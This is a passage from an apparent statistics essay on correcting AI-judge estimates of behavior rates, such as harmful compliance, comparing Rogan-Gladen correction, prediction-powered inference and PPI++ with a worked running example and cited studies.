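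| Input | Its standard error, in points | Slope | Effect on the corrected rate, in points | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent rate | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.84 | 23% |
| Specificity | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.42 | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 8.94 | −0.07 | 0.60 | 12% |

Together they give a standard error of 1.75 points. That figure assumes independent completions, which completions from the same 200 prompts are not.

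Errors in the specificity estimate affect the corrected rate more than errors in the sensitivity estimate, even though the evaluator has 380 completions to estimate specificity from and only 20 for sensitivity. This is because 95% of completions are harmless, so a small error in the false alarm rate applies to nearly all of them, while even a large error in sensitivity affects only the few harmful ones. If the judge's specificity were really 0.94, the corrected rate would be 3.7% instead of 5%, and if it were 0.96, the rate would be 6.25%. Even a ten-point error in sensitivity changes the corrected rate less, to 5.8% if sensitivity were 0.70 and 4.4% if it were 0.90. For common behaviors, such as one with a rate of 90%, sensitivity deserves most of the attention.

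Running the judge on more completions reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the apparent rate. Even with infinitely many completions, the standard error would fall from 1.75 to 1.54 points. Reducing it further would require labeling more completions by hand.

Rogan and Gladen gave this variance formula in 1978, along with a shorter one that keeps only the term for the apparent rate and applies when the error rates are known exactly. In the example, the shorter formula gives 0.84 points, less than half the real uncertainty. An evaluator who takes a judge's sensitivity and specificity from an earlier paper and treats them as constants understates the uncertainty in the same way.

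Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which the corrected rate depends heavily on a few validation labels. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and returned negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only those 32 uninfected people. If none of them had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been slightly negative.

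### The adjusted interval

The obvious 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.6% to 8.4% in the running example. It works badly in small samples. If the judge had happened to flag all 20 harmful completions, its estimated sensitivity would be 1, the formula would assign that estimate no uncertainty, and the interval would be too narrow. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020) notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval is known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

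Lang and Reiczigel, two veterinary statisticians, published a repair in 2014, and Lee and colleagues adopt it for AI judges. It adds a few imaginary observations before calculating anything. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

- Add z²/2, or about two, flagged completions and as many unflagged ones to the judge-only set.
- Add one completion that the judge got right and one that it got wrong to the labelled completions with the behavior, and do the same for those without it.
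- Recalculate the apparent rate, both error rates, the corrected rate and the standard error from these padded counts.
- Move the center of the interval by d, where

**d = 2z² × [ r × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − r) × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ]**

- Take 1.96 standard errors on each side, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

For the running example, sensitivity becomes 17/22, or 0.77, and specificity becomes 362/382, or 0.948. The padded corrected rate is still 5.0%. d moves the interval's center up by 0.2 points, and the interval runs from 1.6% to 8.8%. The uncorrected interval, 7.5% to 10.0%, was much narrower but did not contain the true rate.

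The corrected interval is also wider than the 2.9% to 7.1% that the 400 human labels give alone, because the formula uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not as direct evidence of how often the behavior occurs (20 of 400). PPI++ uses the labels for both, and Chen and colleagues found it more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

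### How the interval performs

Lee and colleagues tested the corrected interval in the same simulation where the uncorrected one had failed, with the same 0.9 and 0.7 judge. Each run also drew 200 labelled responses, half of them truly positive. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 true rates. Runs with 500 labels, and with three other combinations of error rates, gave similar results.

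The intervals are honest but wide. By the variance formula, at a true rate of 50% they would span about 21 points.

The simulation also tests the method under favorable conditions. The program used identical error rates for the labelled and unlabelled responses, so the results check the interval's arithmetic but not whether a real judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Every run also included 100 labelled positives, even when the true rate was 5%. At that rate, someone labelling random completions would need to read about 2,000 to find 100 positives.

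Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. They estimated how often each of six models won, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and treating the human votes as the truth. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the comparisons to estimate the judge's error rates and applied the correction to the other 90%. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, depending on the model.

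Those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate the two best models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, whose true win rates were 85.0% and 78.6%. The six win rates ranged from 21% to 85%, so this tested the method on common outcomes. A harmful compliance rate of 1% or 5% is harder to estimate, because the false alarms then outnumber the real cases.

### Which completions to label

Since specificity and sensitivity don't contribute equally to the variance, an evaluator with a fixed labeling budget can gain by dividing it unevenly. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for this:

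**m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[ (1 − Sp) / (1 − Se) ]**

More labelled completions that show the behavior are needed when the behavior is common or the judge often misses it, and more that lack it are needed when the judge often raises false alarms. Since the error rates are unknown in advance, the procedure starts with a pilot of about ten labelled completions of each kind to estimate them roughly, then divides the remaining labels between the two kinds according to the rule. In the simulation, this gave shorter intervals than an even split.

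For the running example, the rule gives a ratio of 5.2 to 1, or 336 completions without the behavior and 64 with it. The variance formula shows what this and other divisions of 400 labels would achieve:

| Labelled without the behavior | Labelled with it | How chosen | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | Even split | 2.13 |
| 336 | 64 | Lee and colleagues' rule | 1.76 |
| 365 | 35 | Exact minimum of the variance | 1.73 |
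| 380 | 20 | Random labeling | 1.75 |

The rule does much better than an even split and very slightly worse than labeling at random. Its derivation assumes that both error rates are close to zero, so that the apparent rate approximates the true one. Here the apparent rate is 8.75% and the true rate is 5%, so the rule sets the number of harmful completions too high. For rare behaviors, random labeling is already close to the best division, and avoiding an even split matters most.

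In practice, nobody knows which completions show the behavior until somebody has labeled them. At a rate of 5%, finding 64 harmful completions means labeling about 1,280 random completions, more than three times the whole labeling budget. Even finding the pilot's ten would take about 200 labels.

Evaluators can find harmful completions faster by searching among those the judge flagged, since 46% of these are harmful, but the estimated error rates will be badly wrong unless they account for this selection. Suppose people label 100 flagged completions and 100 unflagged ones. They would expect to find about 46 harmful completions in the flagged group and one in the unflagged group. The judge would seem to have caught 46 of 47 harmful completions, a sensitivity of 0.98, and to have cleared only 99 of 153 harmless ones, a specificity of 0.65. With those values, the formula gives a behavior rate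 of −42%.

Weighting each labelled completion by the number of completions it represents fixes the bias. Each flagged one represents 1.75 of the 175 flagged completions, and each unflagged one represents 18.25 of the other 1,825, which brings the sensitivity and specificity estimates back to about 0.82 and 0.95. But the sensitivity estimate now depends heavily on the one labelled harmful completion that the judge missed. If the labellers had found two, the estimate would have been 0.69. The variance formula above also no longer applies, because it assumes that every completion of a given kind was equally likely to be labelled.

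### Impossible rates

The formula returns a negative rate whenever the apparent rate is lower than the estimated false alarm rate, and a rate above 100% whenever the apparent rate is higher than the estimated sensitivity. Negative rates are common when the behavior is rare. If the model in the running example complied with harmful requests 1% of the time, sampling error alone would make its corrected rate negative in roughly a quarter of evaluations.

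Very small labelled subsets make negative corrected rates more likely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an automated check on recommended titles. For one catalog, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. With three labels, the estimated specificity can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a single mistake by the judge raises the estimated false positive rate to 33%, and the correction makes any observed rate below that negative.

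Most users replace a negative corrected rate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a classifier to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, does this whenever the apparent rate is below 3.2%. That threshold is the classifier's estimated false alarm rate, based on three false alarms in 94 labelled pairs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The paper sensibly includes this uncertainty in its intervals by redrawing both error rates in each of 10,000 repetitions, in which it also resamples the 82 scientific papers.

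Replacing negative results with zero makes each estimate more reasonable but biases their average upward, because it shrinks only the underestimates. For the model with a true rate of 1%, the average over many evaluations would be about 1.3%. Anyone who plans to average or compare corrected rates should keep the negative ones. A corrected rate of zero does not mean that the behavior never happens, so readers should look at the upper end of the interval.

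Sometimes a negative result is too large to blame on chance. Lin and colleagues' audit found a 14% false alarm rate, but their judge flagged only 2.88% of responses on another set of requests. With these figures, the formula gives a harmful compliance rate of about −13%, a sign that the audited specificity does not apply to that set. Edwards and colleagues likewise note that an impossible prevalence in medical testing may mean that the validation data do not apply to the people under study. But a plausible result does not confirm that the validation data apply, because the same wrong specificity would have produced a believable estimate if the judge had flagged 20% of responses.

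The correction cannot produce a useful estimate when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with automated agents in which the judge flagged no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. With an apparent rate of zero, the formula gives zero or less for any better-than-chance judge, so only the human review revealed the defects. The paper estimated the judge's sensitivity at about 0.2, but that estimate counted kinds of defect the judge could catch, whereas the apparent rate counted individual turns of conversation. The formula requires both figures to use the same unit.

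### Weak judges

J appears squared in the denominator of the variance, so halving J doubles the standard error if nothing else changes. This is the most serious objection to the method, because the judges people use can be weak. The table applies the error rates from the previous section's audits to the running example, with the same 5% true rate and numbers of completions.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Standard error, in points |
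|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 2.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 | about 12 |

The figure for the last judge is optimistic. That judge would flag only about one of the 20 harmful completions in the labelled subset, and in nearly 30% of such subsets it would flag none. Its estimated J would then be slightly below zero, and the formula would divide by a tiny negative number. The delta method assumes that the estimate changes roughly linearly with small errors, which is false when the denominator might be zero.

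Fiedler found this in real data when two AI judges assessed whether the model Gemma 3 had correctly answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges' estimated J values were 0.09 and 0.18, and the corrected intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1. Fiedler recommends that evaluators always publish J with an interval and make weaker claims when J is low.

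That is good advice, but J alone isn't enough for a rare behavior. The HarmBench classifier and the fine-tuned Mistral both have a higher J than the judge in the running example but give less precise corrected rates, because they raise more false alarms. Evaluators need to publish both error rates and the number of labels used to estimate each.

Some of the imprecision also comes from reducing the judge's graded scores to a yes or no. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares the correction with a method that learns how those scores relate to human labels. For a judge with a J of about 0.44, that method gave intervals nine times narrower.

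### When correcting makes the estimate worse

Removing bias can make an estimate worse if it adds too much variance. Statisticians weigh the two using the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In 2003, Greiner examined this tradeoff for prevalence studies in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*. According to Fiedler's summary, Greiner found that a corrected prevalence can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one.

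In the running example the correction is clearly worth making, because it reduces the root-mean-square error from 3.8 points to 1.75. But at a true rate of 20%, this judge's crossing point, its misses and false alarms cancel. There the raw rate has an error of only 0.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the corrected rate. With 400 random labels, the raw rate has the smaller error for any true rate between about 13% and 28%.

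Lee and colleagues prove that the corrected rate has less bias than the raw one once the labelled subset is large enough. The required subset is small, about 30 labels for a judge that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of completion. This doesn't answer Greiner's objection, because with 30 labels divided evenly between the two kinds, the corrected rate would have a standard error of around 45 percentage points at a true rate of 50%, making the lower bias of no practical use.

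Still, Greiner's result is a weak reason to publish raw rates. An evaluator has to measure the judge's error rates to know that the raw rate is close to the crossing point, and can then use those measurements to make the correction. If the raw rate falls exactly on the estimated crossing point, the formula returns it unchanged, but the evaluator gains an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates.

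The objection is stronger when the goal is to rank models. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues checked how often the estimated win rates put all six models in the correct order. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw rates never produced the correct order, while the corrected rates did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw rates were right in 86% of splits and the corrected rates in only 46%. When they used 40% of the comparisons to estimate error rates instead of 10%, the raw rates were right in 61% of splits and the corrected rates in 75%.

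A correction that used one sensitivity and one specificity for all six models could hardly have changed their order, because it would have applied the same increasing linear function to every rate. The change in order must come from estimating the error rates separately for each model, which gives each model's correction its own sampling error. Separate estimates protect against bias when the judge's error rates differ between models, but they mostly add noise when those differences are small.

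Differences between two corrected rates are subject to the same noise. In the running example, the second model complied with harmful requests 9% of the time, 4 points more than the first. If people label 400 completions from each model, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so its 95% interval includes zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a real case in which two experimental conditions differed by 11.3 points according to an automatic scorer. Correcting each condition separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points, while based on labels from the study's main reference rater, itself a language model, it was 7.0. The interval for the corrected difference, allowing for uncertainty in the error rates, ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, which includes zero and all three estimates. The paper concludes that the corrected difference cannot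 support a headline claim, and the same evidence supports the original 11.3 no better.

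## Correcting the judge's average error: prediction-powered inference

Much of the noise in a Rogan-Gladen correction comes from dividing by J. An evaluator who only wants the behavior rate can avoid the division by estimating the judge's average error and subtracting it. In the running example, the judge flagged 35 of the 400 labelled completions and people marked 20 as harmful, so the judge overcounted by 15 in 400, or 3.75 percentage points. Subtracting that from the apparent rate of 8.75% gives 5%, without calculating sensitivity or specificity.

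Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who use machine-learning predictions, such as predicted protein structures, in place of expensive measurements. A judge's label is a prediction of the human label, so the method applies unchanged to AI evaluations.

### Why it works with any judge

The estimate is

**PPI estimate = apparent rate − (share the judge flags in the labelled subset − share people mark in the labelled subset)**

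The part in parentheses is the judge's average error, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier.

The estimate is unbiased if the labelled subset is a random sample of the completions under study. On average, the judge then flags the same share of the labelled subset as of the other completions, so these two shares cancel. This leaves the share that people marked, which averages to the true rate over many random samples.

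The argument doesn't depend on the judge's quality. A judge that flagged every completion would have an apparent rate of 100% and an average error of 95 points, and the estimate would still be 5%. The judge's mistakes can depend on topic, length or tone in ways nobody understands, and a random sample will contain them in the right proportions on average. The Rogan-Gladen estimator also tolerates such mistakes when its error rates come from a random sample, but it is a ratio of estimates, so it is only approximately unbiased.

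### What random labelling rules out

PPI replaces assumptions about the judge with an assumption about how the evaluator chose the labelled completions. Evaluators can break that assumption without noticing.

PPI's estimate is biased if people label a larger share of the flagged completions than of the unflagged ones and don't adjust for it. If they label 100 of each, they should find about 54 false alarms and one miss. The judge's average error then appears to be 26.5 points, and PPI gives a behavior rate of about −18%. Weighting each labelled completion by the number it represents corrects this, as it did for the Rogan-Gladen estimate. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) gives the general rule of dividing each error by that completion's chance of selection. With those weights, the average error is 3.8 points and the estimate is 4.9%.

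Tuning the judge on the labelled subset is a subtler mistake. If an evaluator reads the disagreements and rewrites the judge's instructions to remove them, the judge will do better on those 400 completions than on the other 2,000, and the correction will be too small. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) therefore tells researchers to tune the judge on separate data, and counts even informal adjustments as cheating. A company that updates the judge model between the two rounds of labelling causes a similar problem, because the errors in the labelled subset then come from a different judge.

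The correction also applies to only one model. In the running example, the judge overstates the first model's rate by 3.75 points. It overstates the second model's true rate of 9% by only 2.75 points, even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models. Reusing the first correction would therefore give the second model a rate of 8%. An evaluator using PPI has to label completions from every model, whereas one using the Rogan-Gladen estimator can reuse the judge's estimated error rates if they really are stable across models.

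*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that pooling the labels from two models into a single correction leaves the comparison between them exactly as biased as the raw judge's, because the same amount is subtracted from both rates. More labels don't reduce that bias. For the agents with memory in *Remembering More, Risking More*, the judge's average error was 3.6 points with an empty memory and 12.9 with a full one. Subtracting the pooled error of 8.2 points from both rates would leave the judge's estimate of the difference at 20 points, but the difference was 11 points according to the human labels. Correcting each rate separately would have recovered the 11.

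### The survey statistician's difference estimator

The formula is much older than language models. Survey statisticians often have a prediction for every member of a population, based on census data for example, but can measure the real quantity only for a sample. In 1976, Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described the difference estimator for this problem. It takes the average prediction over the whole population and adds the average error (measured value minus prediction) in the sample. Mozer compares the two formulas, and they are identical.

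Mozer complains that the literature on PPI doesn't fully acknowledge this debt. That is a little unfair to the original paper, in which Angelopoulos and colleagues state that their estimator of a mean "is the difference estimator". Their additions are mostly for other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and an evaluator measuring a behavior rate needs none of them. The evaluator can, however, use fifty years of results from the survey literature on which units to measure and how to check the sample. One simple check is to compare the share of flagged completions in the labelled subset with the share in the rest. A large gap suggests that the labelled subset wasn't chosen at random.

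The error bar means different things in the two traditions. The survey version treats the 2,400 completions as the whole population, so the only uncertainty comes from not having labeled all of them. The version used for PPI treats them as a sample of what the model might produce. Mozer calls the difference negligible when the labeled share is tiny, but in the running example that share is one sixth. Treating the 2,400 completions as the whole population would lower PPI's standard error from 1.34 points to 1.08. An evaluator who wants to know how often the model misbehaves, rather than how many of these completions were harmful, needs the larger figure.

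### Why plain PPI does worse than the human labels alone

With m labelled completions and n that only the judge has labeled, the variance is

**variance of PPI = Var(judge's error)/m + Var(judge's label)/n**

where the judge's error is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. For the running example, treating completions as independent, this gives a standard error of 1.34 points. The 400 human labels alone give 1.09. Adding 2,000 judge labels has made the estimate worse.

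The reason is that the judge makes more mistakes than there are harmful completions. In the labelled subset, it raised 19 false alarms and missed 4 of the 20 harmful completions, for a total of 23 mistakes. The judge's average error is therefore harder to estimate precisely than the behavior rate itself, because the judge's error has a variance of 0.056, while the human label has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.048. Even unlimited judge labels would only reduce PPI's standard error to 1.18 percentage points.

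This is common when the behavior is rare, since a judge that is right 94% of the time still makes more mistakes than there are instances of the behavior. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) lists this as a limitation of the original method and fixes it by weighting the judge's labels.

### Deriving the weight

PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it:

**PPI++ estimate = human rate + λ × (apparent rate − share the judge flags in the labelled subset)**

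The human rate is the share of the labelled subset that people mark as showing the behavior. Setting the weight λ to 0 leaves out the judge's labels, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The part in parentheses averages zero when the labelled subset is chosen at random, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance.

Suppose the labelled subset happened to contain only 31 flagged completions instead of 35. Its flagged share would then be one percentage point lower than in the rest, so it would probably contain too few harmful completions too. Plain PPI would raise the estimate by one point. But fewer than half of flagged completions are harmful, so four missing flags correspond to only about two missing harmful completions, and the adjustment should be less than half a point.

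The best weight follows from writing out the variance:

**variance = Var(human label)/m − 2λ × Cov/m + λ² × Var(judge's label) × (1/m + 1/n)**

Cov is the covariance of the human and judge labels, which is positive when the judge tends to flag the completions that people mark. As a function of λ this is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

**λ = Cov / [ (1 + m/n) × Var(judge's label) ]**

For yes-or-no labels, the covariance equals rate × (1 − rate) × J. A judge that performs at chance gets a weight of 0, so the estimate uses only the human labels. A judge that does worse than chance gets a negative weight, which is harmless here. For a perfect judge, the weight is n/(n + m), and the formula averages all the completions as if people had labeled every one.

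In the running example, the covariance is 0.0356 and the variance of the judge's label is 0.0798. Their ratio is 0.45, and dividing by 1.2 gives a weight of 0.37. With this weight, the standard error falls to 0.93 points and the interval is 3.2% to 6.8%, compared with 2.9% to 7.1% from the human labels alone and 2.4% to 7.6% from plain PPI. The parabola is symmetric around the best weight, so plain PPI (a weight of 1) beats the human labels alone (a weight of 0) only if the best weight is above one half.

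At the best weight the variance is

**variance of PPI++ = variance from the human labels alone × [ 1 − ρ² × n/(n + m) ]**

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. In the example ρ² is 0.33. The squared correlation therefore limits how many human labels a judge can save.

The next table applies the error rates from the earlier audits to the running example. The human labels alone give a standard error of 1.09 points in every row.

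| Judge | Weight | PPI++ | Plain PPI | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.37 | 0.93 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 0.98 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.16 | 1.04 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.36 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.16 | 1.09 | 1.2 | about 12 |

With the weakest judge, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is useless, but PPI++ does as well as it would with no judge. This is the best argument for PPI++, though the gains in the other rows are modest.

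Mozer describes the weight as an interpretable measure of whether the predictions are helping. I would be careful with that reading, because the weight measures how much an extra flag should move the estimate. In the table, Qwen2.5-7B has a weight of 0.36, almost the same as the much better judge in the first row, because it rarely flags anything and about half of what it flags is real. The squared correlation measures how much the judge helps.

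*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models. In its simulations, the average weight approaches one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one, as expected. Mozer identifies PPI++ with the generalized regression estimator already used in survey statistics, in which the weight is the slope from regressing the true values on the predictions.

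### The most precise estimate the labels allow

PPI++ is the best member of one family of estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, by Chen and colleagues, shows that for yes-or-no labels, no estimator that uses only the two sets of labels does better in large samples, even outside that family.

Their argument uses influence functions, which give the amount by which each completion moves the final estimate. The more these amounts vary, the noisier the estimate. The efficient influence function is the one with the smallest possible variance for a given problem, and an estimator that has it is as precise as the data allow.

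Each completion contributes to the estimate the probability that a completion with the same verdict from the judge is harmful. In the running example, this probability is 46% for a flagged completion and 1.1% for an unflagged one. A completion with a human label also contributes that label minus the probability, scaled up because only one completion in six has a human label. One more flagged completion without a human label raises the estimate by about 0.02 points. One more harmful completion that the judge missed and a person caught raises it by about 0.25 points, some 14 times as much.

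The resulting estimator is easy to calculate:

**rate = share flagged × precision + share not flagged × share of unflagged completions that show the behavior**

The shares flagged and not flagged come from all 2,400 completions, and the shares of each group that truly show the behavior come from the labelled subset. In the example, the rate is 8.75% × 46% plus 91.25% × 1.1%, or 4% plus 1%. The first term is the precision correction that Schwinn and colleagues use, and the second adds the cases the judge missed. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, this formula can't produce a negative rate, because it is a weighted average of two shares.

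PPI++ with the best weight has the same large-sample variance. The judge has only two verdicts, so the best guesses for them always lie on a straight line. The slope of that line is 46% minus 1.1%, and the PPI++ weight is this slope multiplied by n/(n + m). Maximum likelihood, which fits the behavior rate and both error rates together, also has the same large-sample variance.

Chen and colleagues also prove that plain PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator when both use the same random labelled subset, unless the judge is perfect. Write W for the variance of the judge's label among completions with the same human label, averaged over the two kinds of completion:

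**W = rate × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − rate) × specificity × (1 − specificity)**

The two variances are then

- PPI: **Var(judge's label)/n + [ W + (1 − J)² × rate × (1 − rate) ]/m**
- Rogan-Gladen: **[ Var(judge's label)/n + W/m ] / J²**

PPI adds a term to W, while Rogan-Gladen divides everything by J². In the running example, the added term increases W by 6% and the division increases the whole variance by 78%. The division always adds more variance than the PPI term does. W is at least J(1 − J) × rate × (1 − rate), so dividing it by J² increases it by at least (1 − J)² × rate × (1 − rate) × (1 + J)/J. This is more than the term PPI adds, (1 − J)² × rate × (1 − rate), because (1 + J)/J is greater than 1.

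The formulas also imply that PPI++ is exactly as precise as the best weighted average of the Rogan-Gladen estimate and the plain human rate. In the example, that average puts 28% of the weight on the Rogan-Gladen estimate and 72% on the human rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimator alone does not use the human rate, which is the more informative of the two.

The proof assumes that the labelled subset is a random sample of the completions under study, so none of this settles the dispute with Lee and colleagues, who want to reuse labels from a set with a different behavior rate. If the subset isn't a random sample, PPI is biased, and it may be worth accepting a larger variance to use an estimator that can still work.

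### How large the difference is in practice

Chen and colleagues simulated evaluations of 2,000 completions, with true rates from 10% to 90% and judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. People labeled 1%, 5% or 10% of the completions, and the researchers ran each setting 1,000 times. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI. With both at 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and tended to contain the true rate more often than the intended 90%, so they were wider than necessary.

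The tenfold figure reflects Rogan-Gladen's imprecision more than the judge's usefulness. The comparison omits intervals computed from the human labels alone, and with a judge that weak, the variance formula implies that PPI++ intervals are at most 2% narrower than those. For the better judge in the running example, Rogan-Gladen's standard error is about 1.9 times that of PPI++.

The same reservation applies to Chen and colleagues' real data, which come from Chatbot Arena. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using between 414 and 494 comparisons per rival. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, with estimated J values from 0.14 to 0.46. In each of 1,000 random splits, 10% of the comparisons kept their human labels.

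| Method | Width of 90% interval, in points | How often it contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 | about 90% |
| Plain PPI | 35–44 | slightly more than 90% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 | 100% |

In some of these comparisons, intervals from the uncorrected judges never contained the true rate. PPI++ clearly performed best of the methods tested, but the standard formula would have given a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human labels alone. Judges this weak added little or nothing. PPI++ kept them from distorting the estimate, but an evaluator could have done the same by using only the human labels.

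### Using the judge's score instead of its verdict

Many judges produce a score, such as a probability of harm or a rating from 1 to 5, and evaluators convert it to yes or no with a threshold. This discards the difference between a response that scored far above the threshold and one that barely passed it.

Suppose the judge in the running example also gives a score, and 70 of the 80 harmful completions it flags are among its 80 highest-scoring ones. The other 95 flagged completions then contain 10 harmful ones. The efficient estimator can now use three best guesses instead of two: 88% for the 80 highest-scoring completions, 11% for the other flagged ones, and 1.1% for the unflagged ones. Its standard error falls from 0.93 points to 0.77 with the same 400 human labels.

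PPI++ accepts scores directly, but it is no longer guaranteed to be efficient when they can take more than two values. It multiplies every score by the same weight, which treats a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 5. Chen and colleagues tested this by simulating a judge that sorts items into three categories while the true quality varies continuously. When average quality rose by equal steps from one category to the next, all the corrected estimates were equally precise. As they moved the top category further from the others, plain PPI became the least precise, and PPI++ did only slightly better. The narrowest intervals came from learning the average human score separately for each category, or from fitting a flexible curve.

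All the corrected intervals had close to their intended coverage, so a poorly calibrated score makes the intervals wider but not invalid. But learning a separate average for each score requires labels. With 20 harmful completions in the labelled subset, an evaluator can estimate averages for three groups tolerably well, but probably not for ten.

### Trouble with small labelled subsets

With large samples, PPI++ is guaranteed to be no worse than using the human labels alone. In a real evaluation, the best weight is unknown, so the evaluator estimates it from the same labels used to compute the human rate, which makes the errors in the two estimates correlated.

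A labelled subset with unusually few harmful completions produces a human rate that is too low. It also produces a small covariance and therefore a small weight, so the judge's labels raise the estimate less than they should. A subset with unusually many harmful completions produces a large weight, so the judge's labels lower the estimate sharply. Both effects lower the average estimate. With 400 labels the bias is less than 0.1 percentage points, but with 30 labels the average estimate in the running example would be about 3.8% instead of 5%. Taking the weight from an earlier evaluation avoids this bias, since any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased.

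The intervals can fail more severely. At a behavior rate of 5%, a random subset of 30 completions includes no harmful ones about a fifth of the time. The estimated weight is then zero, the estimate is 0%, and the standard formula gives an interval of zero width. Plain PPI fails when the judge agrees with every human label, which would happen in about 17% of random subsets of this size. It then makes no correction and returns the apparent rate of 8.75%, with the same narrow interval that originally misled the evaluator.

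Arawjo tries to make PPI++ safe at these sizes in evalstats, a Python package for analyzing AI evaluations. The package shrinks the estimated weight toward a target that it also estimates from the labels, and it widens the interval to reflect uncertainty in the weight. Both changes matter less as the number of labels grows. The package does not yet handle complete agreement between the judge and the labels. For that case, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items, one false alarm and one miss, which leaves the judge's average error at zero but stops the formula from treating the judge as perfect.

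In Arawjo's simulations, nine statistical tests corrected this way kept their false positive rates near the intended 5% across 2,046 scenarios each, with many kinds of judge bias. The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each condition. These minimums may be reasonable for ratings or common behaviors, but for a behavior with a rate of 5%, 30 labels contain one or two cases on average, and no choice of weight can make up for having so few cases.

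Even with plenty of labels, applying a single weight to all predictions can leave useful information unused. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct an example in which the predictions depend entirely on the quantity that drives the outcome, yet PPI++ gives them a weight of zero. The prediction is high when that quantity is far from its average in either direction, so it rises with the outcome on one side of the average and falls as the outcome rises on the other, and the overall covariance is zero. Using the predictions from only one side makes them useful.

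A judge could behave this way if it detected harm in direct requests but, in fiction, flagged harmless stories and passed those with working instructions. Xu and Sun's method, filtered PPI, uses the labels to find the region where the judge's predictions help and ignores the judge elsewhere. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed region, because the same filter applies to the labelled and unlabelled completions. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result, which covers estimators that use only the judge's verdict, whereas a filter also uses the prompt or the text of the completion. Finding the right region also takes labels, and an evaluator with 20 harmful examples has few to spare.

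## Modelling the errors jointly, with prior knowledge or bounds

PPI++ uses human labels efficiently, but it cannot use the evaluator's other knowledge. For example, someone who has audited the same judge several times may be fairly sure that it wrongly flags between 3% and 6% of harmless completions. Such knowledge could help when only 20 harmful completions have human labels. A third group of methods uses it by fitting one probability model of the human and judge labels to all the completions at once, while favouring plausible values for the judge's error rates.

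### One likelihood for both kinds of label

The model has three unknowns: the behavior rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Together they determine the probability of everything the evaluator observes. In the running example there are six possible observations:

| Observation | Probability | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled: harmful, flagged | rate × sensitivity | 16 |
| Labelled: harmful, not flagged | rate × (1 − sensitivity) | 4 |
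| Labelled: harmless, flagged | (1 − rate) × (1 − specificity) | 19 |
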